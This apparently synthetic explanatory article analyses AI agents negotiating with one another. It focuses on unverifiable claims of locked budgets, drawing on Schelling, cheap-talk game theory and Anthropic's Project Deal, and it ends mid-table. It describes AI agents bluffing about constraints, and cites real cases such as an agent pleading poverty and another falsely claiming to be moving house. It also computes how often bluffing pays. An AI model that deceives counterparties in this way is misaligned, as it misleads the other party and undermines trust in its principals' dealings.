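# Unverifiable Claims of Self-Imposed Constraints in AI-to-AI Negotiation

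## How a claimed constraint can win a bargain

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which software makes and answers offers for a person or an organisation. The software on each side is an agent, and the person or organisation that instructs it is its principal. An agent's counterparty is the opposing agent together with that agent's principal. Language models can negotiate in ordinary prose, so AI agents on both sides of a deal can plead or explain themselves much as people do. An agent can claim that it cannot improve its offer because its budget is locked, its instructions forbid it, or it has bound itself to walk away. The other agent often cannot check this claim. If the claim is true and the other side believes it, it can still win the speaker most of the gains from the deal.

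AI agents have already bargained with each other over real goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week market in December 2025 in which agents running on Claude, the company's AI model, traded for 69 of its employees. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and in what manner. The answers went into a system prompt, the instructions a model reads before a conversation begins. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, made offers and closed sales without human intervention. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

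A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had agents trade books on behalf of employees in six offices. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators to settle binding terms with suppliers. Dealings between agents could plausibly outnumber those involving a person in the future, according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026).

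### A sale with 60 to divide

Suppose a seller's agent is offering an item that costs its principal 40, and the buyer values the item at 100. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices each would accept. The sale creates a gain of 60, called the surplus, which is the difference between the two. Any price between 40 and 100 leaves both sides better off than no deal, and the price determines only how they divide the surplus. At a price of 70, they split it evenly and each side gains 30.

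Now the buyer's agent writes that its principal has locked its limit at 50. At that price the seller gains 10 and the buyer gains 50, which is five-sixths of the surplus. If the seller's agent believes the message, it has good reason to accept, because refusing would gain it nothing. If it holds out for 70 and the lock is real, the talks end in impasse, meaning that the two sides fail to reach a deal that would have benefited both, and the whole surplus of 60 is lost.

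It would not help the seller's agent to know for certain that the buyer values the item at 100, or to be right that 70 is a fair price. Neither would change how the buyer's agent responds when someone asks for 51.

### Schelling's argument

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of why a claimed constraint can win a bargain in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Within the range of prices acceptable to both sides, each side would rather concede than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other. If one side insists on a price, the other can reply that the first would retreat if pressed, so no price in the range is a natural stopping place. Talks end when one side concedes because it thinks the other will not.

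A party can gain by being unable to concede. Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His later commentary, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, traced the idea to graduate school and to reviews of a famous book on game theory, "not the book itself". He then drew his examples from five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

The essay's main illustration is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" persuades nobody, so Schelling advises the buyer to make it true by placing an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000, and showing the seller the record. Even a price of $16,001 would then cost the buyer $21,001 in total, which is more than the house is worth. The seller can therefore see that the buyer does better to refuse any price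 above $16,000. If the forfeit were only $1,000, the buyer would still be willing to pay up to $19,000. Later economists built formal models of commitment around penalties of this sort.

Another case in the essay is closer to an AI agent with a locked limit. A board of directors authorises an agent to pay $16,000 "but not a cent more", and the board cannot meet again for months. If the seller learns all this, the buyer wins, unless the seller is already committed to a higher figure. Schelling concluded from such cases that the agent's instructions must be difficult or impossible to change, and that the other side must be able to see both the instructions and their rigidity. If the seller's agent cannot see that the buyer's agent is locked at 50, it keeps asking for 70, the buyer's agent cannot pay, and the sale fails. If the limit is visible but can easily be changed, the seller has reason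 to press for a higher price.

Even a perfectly binding commitment carries risks for the party that makes it. Schelling imagined two bargainers who post binding letters to each other, each signing before the other's arrives. If the buyer is bound to pay no more than 50 and the seller to accept no less than 80, they have no sale, though any price from 40 to 100 would have suited both. A buyer's agent rarely knows the seller's cost, and if that cost is 40, a commitment to pay at most 35 rules out every price the seller could accept. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that when a party is unsure about its counterparty, demanding more raises the risk of refusal. They attribute the resulting failures to incentives rather than a lack of ability, so more capable AI may not remove them.

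A claimed constraint may also provoke resentment. Schelling allowed that an enraged seller might keep the house out of spite. Similarly, PYMNTS reports that in a study of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, agents routinely walked away from an opponent that had been instructed that only winning mattered.

### What "locked at 50" can mean

The lock does not change the buyer's reservation price. The item is still worth 100 to the buyer, and the principal would still be better off paying 60 or 90 than going without. A self-imposed constraint is a limit that a party places on its own choices, tighter than its reservation price requires, so the party refuses some deals that would benefit it. "The item is worth only 50 to us" would be a different claim. Evidence about that claim would include what the buyer needs the item for and what substitutes cost, while evidence about a lock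 concerns the agent's instructions and who can change them.

Schelling wrote that commitments change the "true" reservation prices "for all practical purposes". This is right for a commitment nobody can undo, but misleading when the principal can lift the limit, because the value is still 100 and gives the principal a reason to lift it.

A principal can have an honest reason for setting a limit below its reservation price. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026), an economic model of such markets, treats both agents as "constrained delegates". A buyer may cap its agent's spending, and a seller may restrict its agent's discounts. A buyer willing to pay 100 may set a lower cap because it does not trust software with the full amount. The motive does not change what the agent can pay today, but it probably affects how readily the buyer would raise the cap if asked.

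The buyer's agent could therefore send the same message in quite different situations. In one, the message is true. The agent's instructions forbid any price above 50 and nobody will change them before the talks end, so a seller that holds out for 70 loses the 10 it could have gained. This fits Hammond and colleagues' definition of a commitment, a course of action that a party cannot abandon, or can abandon only at significant cost. They call a commitment credible when others believe that the party will follow through, so others may doubt a real constraint or believe an invented one.

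The message may instead be a bluff. Perhaps the agent has authority to pay 90, or has no limit at all, and sends the message because it tends to work. A seller's agent that stands firm can then still get 70.

The claim may also be true but revocable. The agent's instructions do set a limit of 50, but the principal could raise it with one message. Schelling's bet has the same weakness. The seller can bargain with the third party instead, offering a modest sum to release the buyer and threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing. Similarly, a seller facing a revocable limit can try to get the buyer's principal to consider raising it.

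The line between bluffing and resolve is not always clear. Schelling asked what to make of a buyer who feels firmly resolved to pay no more than 16, but only because it is confident the seller will give in. Such a buyer may not know what it would do if the seller refused.

In all these situations the seller's agent reads the same sentence. Economists call a message of this kind cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by sending it, it binds no one, and the receiver cannot check it. Schelling imagined a sect whose members treat "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A member who says "$16,000, cross my heart" has made a final offer, while an outsider who says "$19,000" is only "bargaining". An agent that reports a locked limit without proof is in the outsider's position. Its claim does not bind it, but may still carry some information, as cheap talk does in some equilibria that game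 theorists have found.

In Project Deal, an agent pleaded that it had little money after announcing that it had up to $100 to spend. An employee had asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and the agent advertised for a bicycle. When the seller's agent asked for around $75, it said it "ain't got much" and offered $55. The seller's agent proposed splitting the difference, and they closed at $65. Since that is the midpoint between the asking price and the offer, the plea may have had no effect.

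### What changes when the negotiators are AI agents

Human agents have always had private instructions, but when the agent is software, an outsider can observe less of the arrangement between agent and principal, and the principal can change it more quickly.

Another exchange in Project Deal shows the first difference. An agent offered $3 for nineteen ping-pong balls and explained that its human had allowed it a single purchase, below $5, as a treat for itself. Anthropic confirms that the employee had told the agent to buy itself a present. The seller's agent had no way of knowing that, but it agreed enthusiastically to sell. The buyer's agent could have claimed a $5 cap just as easily if the employee had set none. Pasting in its whole system prompt would not have proved the cap either, because the seller's agent could not have verified the pasted text. Schelling's board of directors, by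 contrast, has rules and a calendar that a seller might inspect.

An agent can make false statements even when its principal isn't trying to deceive anyone. Another agent in the same market said it had been busy moving into a new place, which Anthropic attributes to the model playing a human rather than an AI representative.

Schelling's other requirement, that the instructions be hard to change, is harder to meet with AI agents. His examples rely on obstacles such as a legislature out of session or a messenger out of reach, but a principal can rewrite a system prompt between two messages and tell nobody. Project Deal happened to have such an obstacle, because its agents could not go back to their principals once trading began. Any limits in their prompts therefore stayed in force to the end. But the other agents could not see those limits, so an agent with a fixed limit of 50 would have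 been bound by it without being able to prove it.

Anthropic adds that it does not think agents should run this way in the real world, and the alternatives are still undecided. Colliander (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *AI ska förhandla din lön* that the company has been asking law firms how agents should represent people. It has explored having the user sign a document that confirms the agent's task and rules. It is also weighing how often an agent should check in with its principal, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". The frequency of check-ins affects bargaining power. Each consultation is a chance to lift a limit, so an agent that must report back often will find it harder to claim that its limit is final.

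Software is easy to copy, as Hammond and colleagues point out, and one set of instructions can serve in any number of negotiations. The overall winner of the 180,000-negotiation study took part in nearly 400 of them. Adding a bluff about a locked limit takes one edit, and every copy can then use it. For a principal whose limit really is locked, more negotiations mean more lost deals. A buyer that applies a limit of 50 to 400 sellers loses every deal in which the seller's cost is above 50.

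Schelling saw that a party in many negotiations at once has a convincing reason to stand firm, since a concession to one counterparty would become a precedent for the rest. This only works if the others can observe both the opening position and the outcome, which they often cannot when the negotiators are AI agents. Hammond and colleagues also note that a deployer can create or destroy agents so easily that the agents may earn little trust by default. A deployer can delete an agent caught bluffing and replace it with an identical copy under a new name.

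A principal whose agent gets the worse deal may never find out. In parallel runs of Project Deal, Anthropic gave some employees a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5, without telling them. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet the employees rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Anthropic did not isolate the effect of claims about constraints, which may account for none of that gap in prices. But a seller whose agent accepted 50 from a buyer that would have paid 70 would also see only a completed sale and a profit of 10.

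## Checking whether the constraint would bind if it were real

A seller's agent that reads "our limit is locked at 50" can ask what would happen if the limit were real and the agent held out for 70 anyway. It can do this without first judging whether the message is honest. If the buyer's principal would raise the limit, it hardly matters whether the limit existed.

To judge whether the limit would bind, the seller's agent needs to know who imposed it, who can lift it, what lifting it would cost, and whether the seller could have seen the buyer impose it. The cost is the easiest of these to quantify. The buyer values the item at 100, so paying 70 gains it 30 before the cost of lifting the limit, while losing the sale gains it nothing. If lifting the limit costs less than 30, the buyer does better to pay 70. If it costs 35, the buyer would lose by paying 70 but still gain by paying 60. The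 seller doesn't know the buyer's valuation, but it can often distinguish a cost near zero from one that would use up the buyer's whole gain.

### The usual constraints

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware as commitment devices. A negotiating agent is likely to hear about constraints based on any of these.

| Constraint | Who imposes it | Who can lift it | Cost of lifting it | Can the other side see it? |
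|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget cap | The principal | The principal | Little, unless the money has another use | Rarely |
| Limited authority | The agent's organisation | A superior | A delay and someone's attention | Sometimes, in published approval rules |
| Line in the agent's instructions | The principal or the firm running the agent | Anyone who can edit the instructions | One edit | No |
| Deadline | An outside event, or the party itself | Nobody, or the party itself | Nothing, if the party chose it | Often, if the event is public |
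| Public pledge | The party | The party | Lost standing with the audience | Yes |
| Penalty owed to a third party | The party, by contract | The third party | The penalty, or the price of a waiver | Only if the party shows the contract |
| Lock in code | Whoever deploys the code | Whoever can change the code, if anyone | From almost nothing to impossible | If the code is open and demonstrably in use |

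A budget cap and an instruction can both seem fixed during a negotiation because the agent may be unable to change them. The principal can easily change either. A cap is firmer if the agent pays from an account that holds only 50, since a larger payment would fail even if the agent agreed to it. A limit that exists only as text depends on the model obeying it, and language models sometimes overstep real limits.

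An agent that says it cannot approve more than 50 implies that somebody else can. The seller then needs to know whether that person can be reached before the talks end. Negotiators sometimes deliberately reduce their own authority. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, quotes Schelling's example of union officials who want a wage of $2 and expect management to offer $1.60. They persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less than $2, so the officials could then lose their positions by accepting less.

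Governments can commit themselves to a position by making public statements before international talks. Muthoo expects this tactic to work better for a minority government in a strong democracy than for an unelected one, because voters can punish a government for backing down. Similarly, a company has little to lose by breaking a pledge never to sell below its list price if its other customers never learn what it charged.

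A deadline can weaken the party that announces it. The more patient side tends to get the larger share of the surplus, so a buyer that needs the item by five o'clock has revealed that delay hurts it. The deadline helps the buyer only if the seller must take or leave the buyer's offer when time runs out. If the buyer chose to let its offer expire at noon, it can repeat the offer a minute later.

How firmly a penalty owed to a third party binds a seller depends largely on how easily that party would waive it. For example, a seller that had promised its earlier customers a refund if it ever charged less would find it harder to buy off hundreds of customers than one friend holding a bet.

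A lock in code can be the firmest constraint, such as a program that holds the buyer's funds and releases no more than 50 to any seller. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025), a paper about software agents that can commit to forget information, notes that commitments to source code have problems when the other side cannot inspect all of the code or when someone can modify it afterwards. Cryptography can make some locks visible to a counterparty. Even then, the principal may have a second account that the lock does not cover.

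### How the cost of backing down affects the price

Most of these constraints are partial commitments, meaning that a party can back down but may incur a cost. *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) analyzes how these revocation costs affect the division of a surplus. Both sides simultaneously announce the share they want. Either can later accept less, at a cost that grows with the size of the concession. If the two demands add up to more than the whole, the model applies the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains after subtracting revocation costs. Under certain assumptions, the game has a single equilibrium, in which a party's share rises with its marginal cost of revoking.

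The simplest version charges party A a cost of kA for every unit it concedes, and party B a cost of kB. Call A's share of the surplus x, which leaves 1 − x for B. Suppose the demands overlap slightly, so both sides have to give way a little. Moving a unit of surplus from A to B costs A the unit plus a further penalty, or 1 + kA. It benefits B by the unit plus the penalty B no longer pays, or 1 + kB. The product of the two gains is largest when A's proportional loss from such a move equals B's proportional gain. As the overlap shrinks to nothing, the gains approach x and 1 − x, and the condition becomes

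(1 + kA) / x = (1 + kB) / (1 − x)

which rearranges to

x = (1 + kA) / (2 + kA + kB)

In equilibrium, the demands add up to exactly the surplus and neither side incurs a penalty. A side that asked for more would have to back down and incur one. Under any other division, the side getting less than the formula gives could have asked for slightly more and gotten it.

In the running example, suppose the buyer has k = 4 and the seller has k = 0. Paying 51 instead of 50 would cost the buyer 1 in price and 4 in penalty. The formula gives the buyer five-sixths of the surplus, or 50 of the 60, so the price is 50. If both had k = 0, they would split the surplus evenly at a price of 70.

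| Buyer's k | Seller's k | Buyer's gain | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 4 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 9 | 0 | 54.5 | 45.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 70 |

The first unit of k gains the buyer 10, while raising k from 4 to 9 gains it only 4.5. If the seller takes on the same cost as the buyer, the price returns to 70.

The exact price depends on what happens after the demands clash. Muthoo's model in effect lets the two sides keep renegotiating. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, studied the opposite case, in which each side gets one chance to stick to its demand or accept the other's offer. With k = 4 for the buyer and 0 for the seller, that game has equilibria at any price from 40 to 52. The buyer keeps its advantage in both models, but the formula's figure of 50 is less secure than it looks.

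A lump-sum penalty like Schelling's bet works differently. A buyer that forfeits 20 for paying anything above 50 still gains from any price below 80. The forfeit is the same at 75 as at 51, so it gives the buyer no more reason to refuse the higher price, and the seller may as well ask for 75.

Muthoo's formula also assumes that both sides know both costs. If the buyer really has k = 4 and has demanded a price of 50, it will refuse anything above 60, because at 60 the penalty of 40 equals its entire gain. A seller that wrongly believes the buyer's k is 0 and insists on 70 therefore makes no sale. An agent that invents a penalty has k = 0 whatever it says, and under the formula, a seller that knows this has no reason to accept 50.

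### When the costs are uncertain

*Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (Dutta, 2011) describes a model that the economist Vincent Crawford published in 1982. Each side decides whether to attempt a commitment and what share to demand. Each then learns what it would lose by backing down, but not what the other would lose, and chooses whether to hold to its demand or give way. Two rational parties can both find that they would lose a lot by backing down, so both hold to their demands and the surplus is lost.

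Dutta gives a simpler version in which backing down costs either nothing or more than the whole surplus. Suppose each side has a 40% chance of the high cost. In one equilibrium, each demands 42 of the 60, so the buyer asks for a price of 58 and the seller for 82. If backing down is free for both, they meet at 70. If only one faces the high cost, it gets its 42. Both face the high cost 16% of the time, and then there is no sale. Each side averages 25.2, less than the 30 from an even split.

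The buyer and seller cannot just agree to ask for 30 each, because either could do better by asking for more. If the seller asks for 30, a buyer that asks for 45 can expect 31.5. The buyer will sometimes be stuck while the seller is free to give way, and the chance that both are stuck is small enough to be worth taking. In this version, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse when the probability of a high cost is below one half. Crawford found that equilibria without that risk typically exist when high costs are likely, since each side then has more reason to fear that the other cannot give way.

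The result depends on what the parties learn. Dutta also considers a case where both sides face the same cost, which can be anything from zero to more than the whole surplus. If both learn it almost exactly before choosing whether to stick to their demands, impasse no longer occurs in equilibrium. Asking for more then backfires, because the other side would get less by accepting and so finds it easier to refuse.

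Negotiations between AI agents will often be closer to Crawford's case. A principal that sets a cap beforehand may not know whether it will be free to reconsider when its agent gets stuck. The principal finds out later, but the counterparty may never find out.

### Instructions that the other side cannot see

If the seller cannot see the buyer's limit and insists on 70, a limit below 70 does nothing but lose the sale, however expensive it is to lift. The buyer's principal therefore does best to let its agent pay 70. The seller can work this out too, so it has no reason to expect a lower limit.

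Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that unobservable contracts with agents cannot serve as commitments if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of motivating an agent, and if principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Under these conditions, the game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes (those in which no party can gain by changing its own strategy alone) with or without the agents. Katz thought these conditions would typically fail. When they do, terms that a principal adopts only to motivate its agent or to share risk may commit the agent as a side effect. A buyer that caps its agent's spending because it distrusts software may be in a similar position. The seller can expect such a cap without seeing it, because the buyer had a reason to set it that was unrelated to this seller.

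A later paper, Fershtman and Kalai's *Unobserved Delegation* (1997), describes other exceptions, in which delegation helps even though nobody observes it. The benefit depends on whether the principal gives its delegate incentives or instructions, whether the interaction may repeat, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement.

*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) studies cases where one side can see that the other has hired a delegate, but not on what terms. In its example, a proposer can make a low offer, which gives it $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which reverses the amounts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder playing for itself would accept $1 rather than nothing, so the proposer makes the low offer. The responder can instead hire a delegate under a contract that pays only for rejecting a low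 offer or accepting a high one. If the proposer could read that contract, it would make the high offer.

When the proposer cannot read the delegate's contract, the game has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the responder hires nobody, because the proposer would be too likely to make a delegate the low offer. The proposer would do so if it saw at least a one-in-five chance that the delegate was soft, meaning that its contract pays it to accept any offer. In the other, the responder hires a delegate, usually a tough one, and gets the high offer. Koçkesen and Ok consider the second more reasonable. Hiring costs money, and a soft delegate would bring in no more than the responder could get alone, so the proposer should infer that anyone who pays for a delegate has hired a tough one.

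This argument requires that hiring be visible and costly, and that nobody renegotiate the contract once bargaining begins. AI agents fit these conditions poorly. A principal may use an agent just to save time, so the agent's presence is weak evidence of what its instructions are, and the principal can change those instructions between two messages.

People may also draw the opposite inference. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) reports an experiment with a similar game in which responders who used an unobserved delegate got a smaller share. Proposers thought the delegates would be more willing to accept tough offers.

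Publishing the instructions does not fully solve the problem if the principal can secretly rewrite them. In *Competing Vertical Structures*, Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) modelled contracts that principals announce publicly but can always renegotiate in secret. Whether the announcement committed a principal at all depended on how each agent's best action varied with the other's, and on how the opponent's actions directly affected each principal.

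### Constraints that the other side sees imperfectly

In theory, even a small chance that the other side observes a commitment incorrectly can make it ineffective. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of moving first disappears when the second mover observes the first mover's choice with slight noise.

Suppose the seller's agent receives a report on whether the buyer has locked its limit, and the report is right 99% of the time. If the seller were certain that the buyer always locks, it would dismiss any report to the contrary as an error and settle for 50. The buyer could then skip the lock, keep its freedom to pay more if it had to, and still get the item for 50, so the seller's certainty would be unfounded. In the only equilibrium where neither side randomises, the buyer does not lock and the seller ignores the report.

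*The Fragility of Commitment* reaches a similar result when the observation is accurate but making it slightly reduces the second mover's payoff. It also shows that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on ruling out random choices. If the first mover commits nearly always but not quite, the second mover has a reason to pay attention to the signal. They proved that Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium of this sort, and that its outcome is close to the one with perfect observation when the noise is small.

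Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions on students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Twenty first movers in each group chose whether to commit in each of five rounds, with a new partner each time. When the signal was wrong 1% of the time, 13 of the 20 committed in the first round and 19 in the last. When it was wrong 10% of the time, the number rose from 7 to 14. With a perfect signal, it fell from 15 to 14, which they attributed mainly to boredom.

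These results favour van Damme and Hurkens, and suggest that a slightly unreliable view of a real lock may still be useful to both sides. But the students learned after every round what their partners had done, whereas a seller's agent in a private sale often would not find out.

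## Deciding how much weight an unproven claim deserves

Suppose the buyer's agent has written that it cannot go above 50, and the seller's agent has worked out that nobody could lift such a limit before the talks end. The seller's agent still doesn't know whether the limit exists, but must choose between accepting 50 and insisting on 70.

Accepting 50 gains the seller 10 for certain. Insisting on 70 gains it 30 if the claim is false and nothing if it is true. Call the probability that the claim is true p. Insisting is then worth 30(1 − p) on average, so the seller does better to yield only if

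10 > 30(1 − p), which means p > 2/3

The claim has to be more than twice as likely to be true as false. A claimed cap counts as false if the principal would raise it on request.

The threshold depends on the size of the concession. If the buyer claims to be locked at 60, yielding gains the seller 20 and makes sense once p exceeds 1/3. At 65, the threshold falls to 1/6. The seller's alternatives also matter. If this buyer walks away and the seller can fall back on another sale worth 5 to it, the threshold for accepting 50 rises from 2/3 to 4/5. If the other sale is worth more than 10, the seller should never accept 50.

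### Why the claim may carry no information

Suppose that 20% of buyers are capped at 50 and the other 80% could pay up to 100. Suppose also that an uncapped buyer that claims a cap pays 50 if the seller yields and 70 if the seller insists, and that it would have paid 70 without the claim. As long as some sellers might yield, every uncapped buyer does best to claim a cap.

The capped buyers make the same claim because it is true. Since every buyer now sends the same message, the seller learns nothing from it, and p stays at 20%. Insisting earns the seller 24 on average (an 80% chance of 30) and yielding earns 10, so the seller should insist. The uncapped buyers then pay 70, and the capped buyers get no deal even though they told the truth.

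By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true equal the starting odds that the buyer is capped, multiplied by how much likelier a capped buyer is to make the claim than an uncapped one. The starting odds are 1 to 4, and the seller needs 2 to 1 for the claim to be worth believing. Capped buyers would therefore have to be at least eight times as likely to make the claim, so no more than one uncapped buyer in eight could be bluffing. The wording matters only if uncapped buyers would be less likely than capped ones to use it. Language models can produce a detailed and regretful account of a budget freeze as easily as a bare sentence, so detail alone is weak evidence.

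In what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, the listener ignores everything the speaker says. Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain in *Cheap Talk* that such an equilibrium always exists. If the listener ignores every message, the speaker has no reason to choose its words carefully, and if the words are unrelated to the truth, the listener is right to ignore them.

They illustrate the problem with a worker, Sally, whose employer must give her either a demanding or an undemanding job and wants to match the job to her ability, which it cannot see. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she will tell the employer how able she is, and it can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it. The employer then keeps its initial 50-50 estimate and gives her the undemanding job, which is the better choice for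 the employer at those odds. A buyer claiming a cap is like Sally in the second case, because it wants the seller to believe in the cap whether or not the cap exists.

Farrell and Rabin call the babbling equilibrium absurd in the first case, where Sally has no reason to lie, and they don't conclude that listeners should ignore free talk in general. People who share a language start from what the words usually mean, then ask questions such as "Why would she want me to think that?" When a buyer claims a cap, the answer is the same whether the buyer is honest or bluffing.

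### When free talk does carry information

Cheap talk can be partly informative when the speaker wants to exaggerate by only a limited amount. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave the standard analysis of a better-informed sender whose message influences what a receiver does. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible values of what it knows into ranges and in effect reports only which range the truth falls in.

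A numerical example shows why vague statements can be informative when precise ones cannot. Suppose a worker's ability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and she wants her employer to overestimate it by 10 points. If the employer took her figure at face value, she would add 10. If the employer subtracted 10 to compensate, she would add 20, and so on, so the employer learns nothing from an exact figure.

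But suppose she can say only "below 30" or "above 30". The employer then estimates her ability at 15 or 65, the middle of each range. A worker whose ability is 20 wants an estimate of 30. That is closer to 15 than to 65, so she truthfully says "below 30". A worker at 40 wants an estimate of 50, so she truthfully says "above 30". A worker at exactly 30 wants an estimate of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. If workers wanted to be thought 25 or more points abler than they are, no dividing line would work, and the employer would learn nothing from what they said.

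A buyer naming its cap wants the seller to believe the cap is as low as it can be without making the seller give up on the sale. *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) identifies this tradeoff. A party that sounds less keen may get a better price, but it also makes the other side more likely to stop negotiating. Parties with a lot to gain from the trade are less willing to take that risk, so how keen a party sounds can be evidence of how keen it is.

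A seller can sometimes believe what a buyer says about its interest even though saying it costs nothing. Suppose keen buyers value an item at 100 and lukewarm buyers value it at 60. The seller charges 70 to buyers that sound keen and 50 to those that sound lukewarm, but it has other enquiries to answer and follows up only half of the lukewarm ones. A keen buyer gains 30 by admitting that it is keen. Pretending to be lukewarm would give it a 50% chance of gaining 50, or 25 on average. A lukewarm buyer would lose 10 by paying 70, so it also does best to be honest. If the seller followed up more than 60% of the lukewarm enquiries, keen buyers would start to pretend.

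So a seller's agent can ask what the buyer risked by making its claim. A buyer that announces a cap of 50 risks ending the negotiation if the seller has other customers waiting or might well have a cost of 55. In the running example, the buyer risks nothing because the seller always answers with a price of 70.

Sellers on eBay seem to make this trade between price and the chance of a sale. Chicago Policy Review's *Cheap Talk and the Economics of Negotiation* describes a study of eBay listings based on the idea that impatient sellers choose round prices to signal weakness, while patient sellers choose precise ones. Round-number listings sold for 5 to 8% less than nearby precise ones, but they received their first offers about 6 to 11 days sooner and were 3 to 5% likelier to sell. Sellers with precise prices were less likely to accept similar offers, so the type of price helped predict how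 a seller would behave. However, the informative signal in this market is an admission of weakness, whereas a claim to be locked at 50 is a claim of strength that impatient parties would also like to make.

Some forms of bargaining leave no room for informative talk. *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2026) models a buyer and a seller who can exchange several rounds of messages before the seller posts its prices. It proves that with a single good, talk cannot help either party. Talk can help both when the seller has several goods or several units to sell, when one side's information affects the other's valuation, or when the two will deal again. The single-good result probably differs from Farrell and Gibbons's because the seller sets the price after listening and can use any sign of keenness against the buyer. With several goods, a buyer can say which one it prefers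 without saying how much it would pay.

In practice, talk about price can help even in one-off sales. *Competition modulates buyers' reaction to sellers' cheap talk*, published in 2026, reports a laboratory experiment in which sellers could make non-binding price requests. The requests helped pairs close deals that offered little gain to either side. Buyers' bids also moved toward the requested price, though less so when there was competition. More precise requests drew more precise bids but did not change the selling price, which fits poorly with the eBay result.

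### A bluff that costs something when it fails

Calling a bluff usually reduces the surplus. The extra messages take time, the buyer's agent has to explain why it can now exceed its locked budget, and the seller may want stricter payment terms from a buyer it has just caught lying. Suppose these effects together reduce the surplus by 20%, from 60 to 48, and the two sides share the loss equally. If the seller insists and the buyer turns out to be uncapped, each now gains 24 instead of 30.

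| Buyer | Seller yields at 50 | Seller insists on 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Capped, says so | Seller 10, buyer 50 | No sale |
| Uncapped, claims a cap | Seller 10, buyer 50 | Seller 24, buyer 24 |
| Uncapped, claims nothing | Does not arise | Seller 30, buyer 30 |

The seller now has less to gain by insisting, so it needs less confidence to yield. It does better to accept 50 if

10 > 24(1 − p), which means p > 7/12

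or about 58%, down from 67%.

No outcome is stable if everyone behaves predictably. If sellers always yielded, every uncapped buyer would bluff, only 20% of claims would be true, and sellers would do better to insist. If sellers always insisted, an uncapped buyer would get 24 by bluffing and 30 by keeping quiet, so none would bluff. Every claim would then be true, and sellers would give up 10 each time they insisted. In equilibrium, some uncapped buyers bluff and sellers yield some of the time, at rates that leave each side indifferent between its options.

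Sellers are indifferent when exactly 7/12 of claims are true. Let b be the share of uncapped buyers who bluff. The capped buyers are 0.2 of the total and the bluffers are 0.8b, so

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8b) = 7/12

b = 5/28, or about 18%

Uncapped buyers are indifferent when bluffing is worth the 30 they would gain without it. Let y be the probability that the seller yields:

50y + 24(1 − y) = 30

y = 6/26 = 3/13, or about 23%

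In a group of 455 buyers, a size chosen to keep every count whole, 91 are capped and 364 are not. All the capped buyers and 65 of the others claim a cap, making 156 claims. Sellers yield to 36 of these claims, 21 from capped buyers and 15 from bluffers. In the other 120 cases, they insist on a price of 70. The 50 bluffers among these buyers pay it, and the 70 who are truly capped leave without a deal.

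A buyer with a real cap therefore loses its deal 10 times in 13, even though most claims of a cap are true. The seller cannot treat it any better than a bluffer, because both send the same message. A principal that sets a real limit of 50 and cannot prove it should expect its agent to lose the deal about three-quarters of the time in a market like this one. Whether the limit is worth the lost deals depends on why the principal set it.

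A higher share of capped buyers would not make the claim more believable. If 40% of buyers were capped, 48% of the uncapped ones would bluff, and 7/12 of the claims would still be true. Sellers would also yield just as often, because their rate of yielding has to balance the bluffer's gains and losses, which have not changed. This changes once more than 7/12 of all buyers are capped, when every uncapped buyer bluffs and sellers yield to everyone.

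It also matters who bears the loss. If the whole loss of 12 fell on the bluffer, as it might under a rule that fined liars, the seller's threshold would return to 2/3. One in eight uncapped buyers would bluff, and sellers would yield three times in eight.

### How a habit of yielding invites false claims

Buyers adapt to how sellers behave, including to any fixed degree of trust a developer might want to give its selling agent. For example, the developer might tell the agent to accept a claimed cap whenever it seems more plausible than not. Suppose all sellers follow the same policy, buyers know it, and everything else is as before.

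| How often sellers yield to a claimed cap | Uncapped buyers who bluff | Claims that are true | Seller's average gain per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | All | 20% | 10.0 |
| 2 times in 5 | All | 20% | 15.5 |
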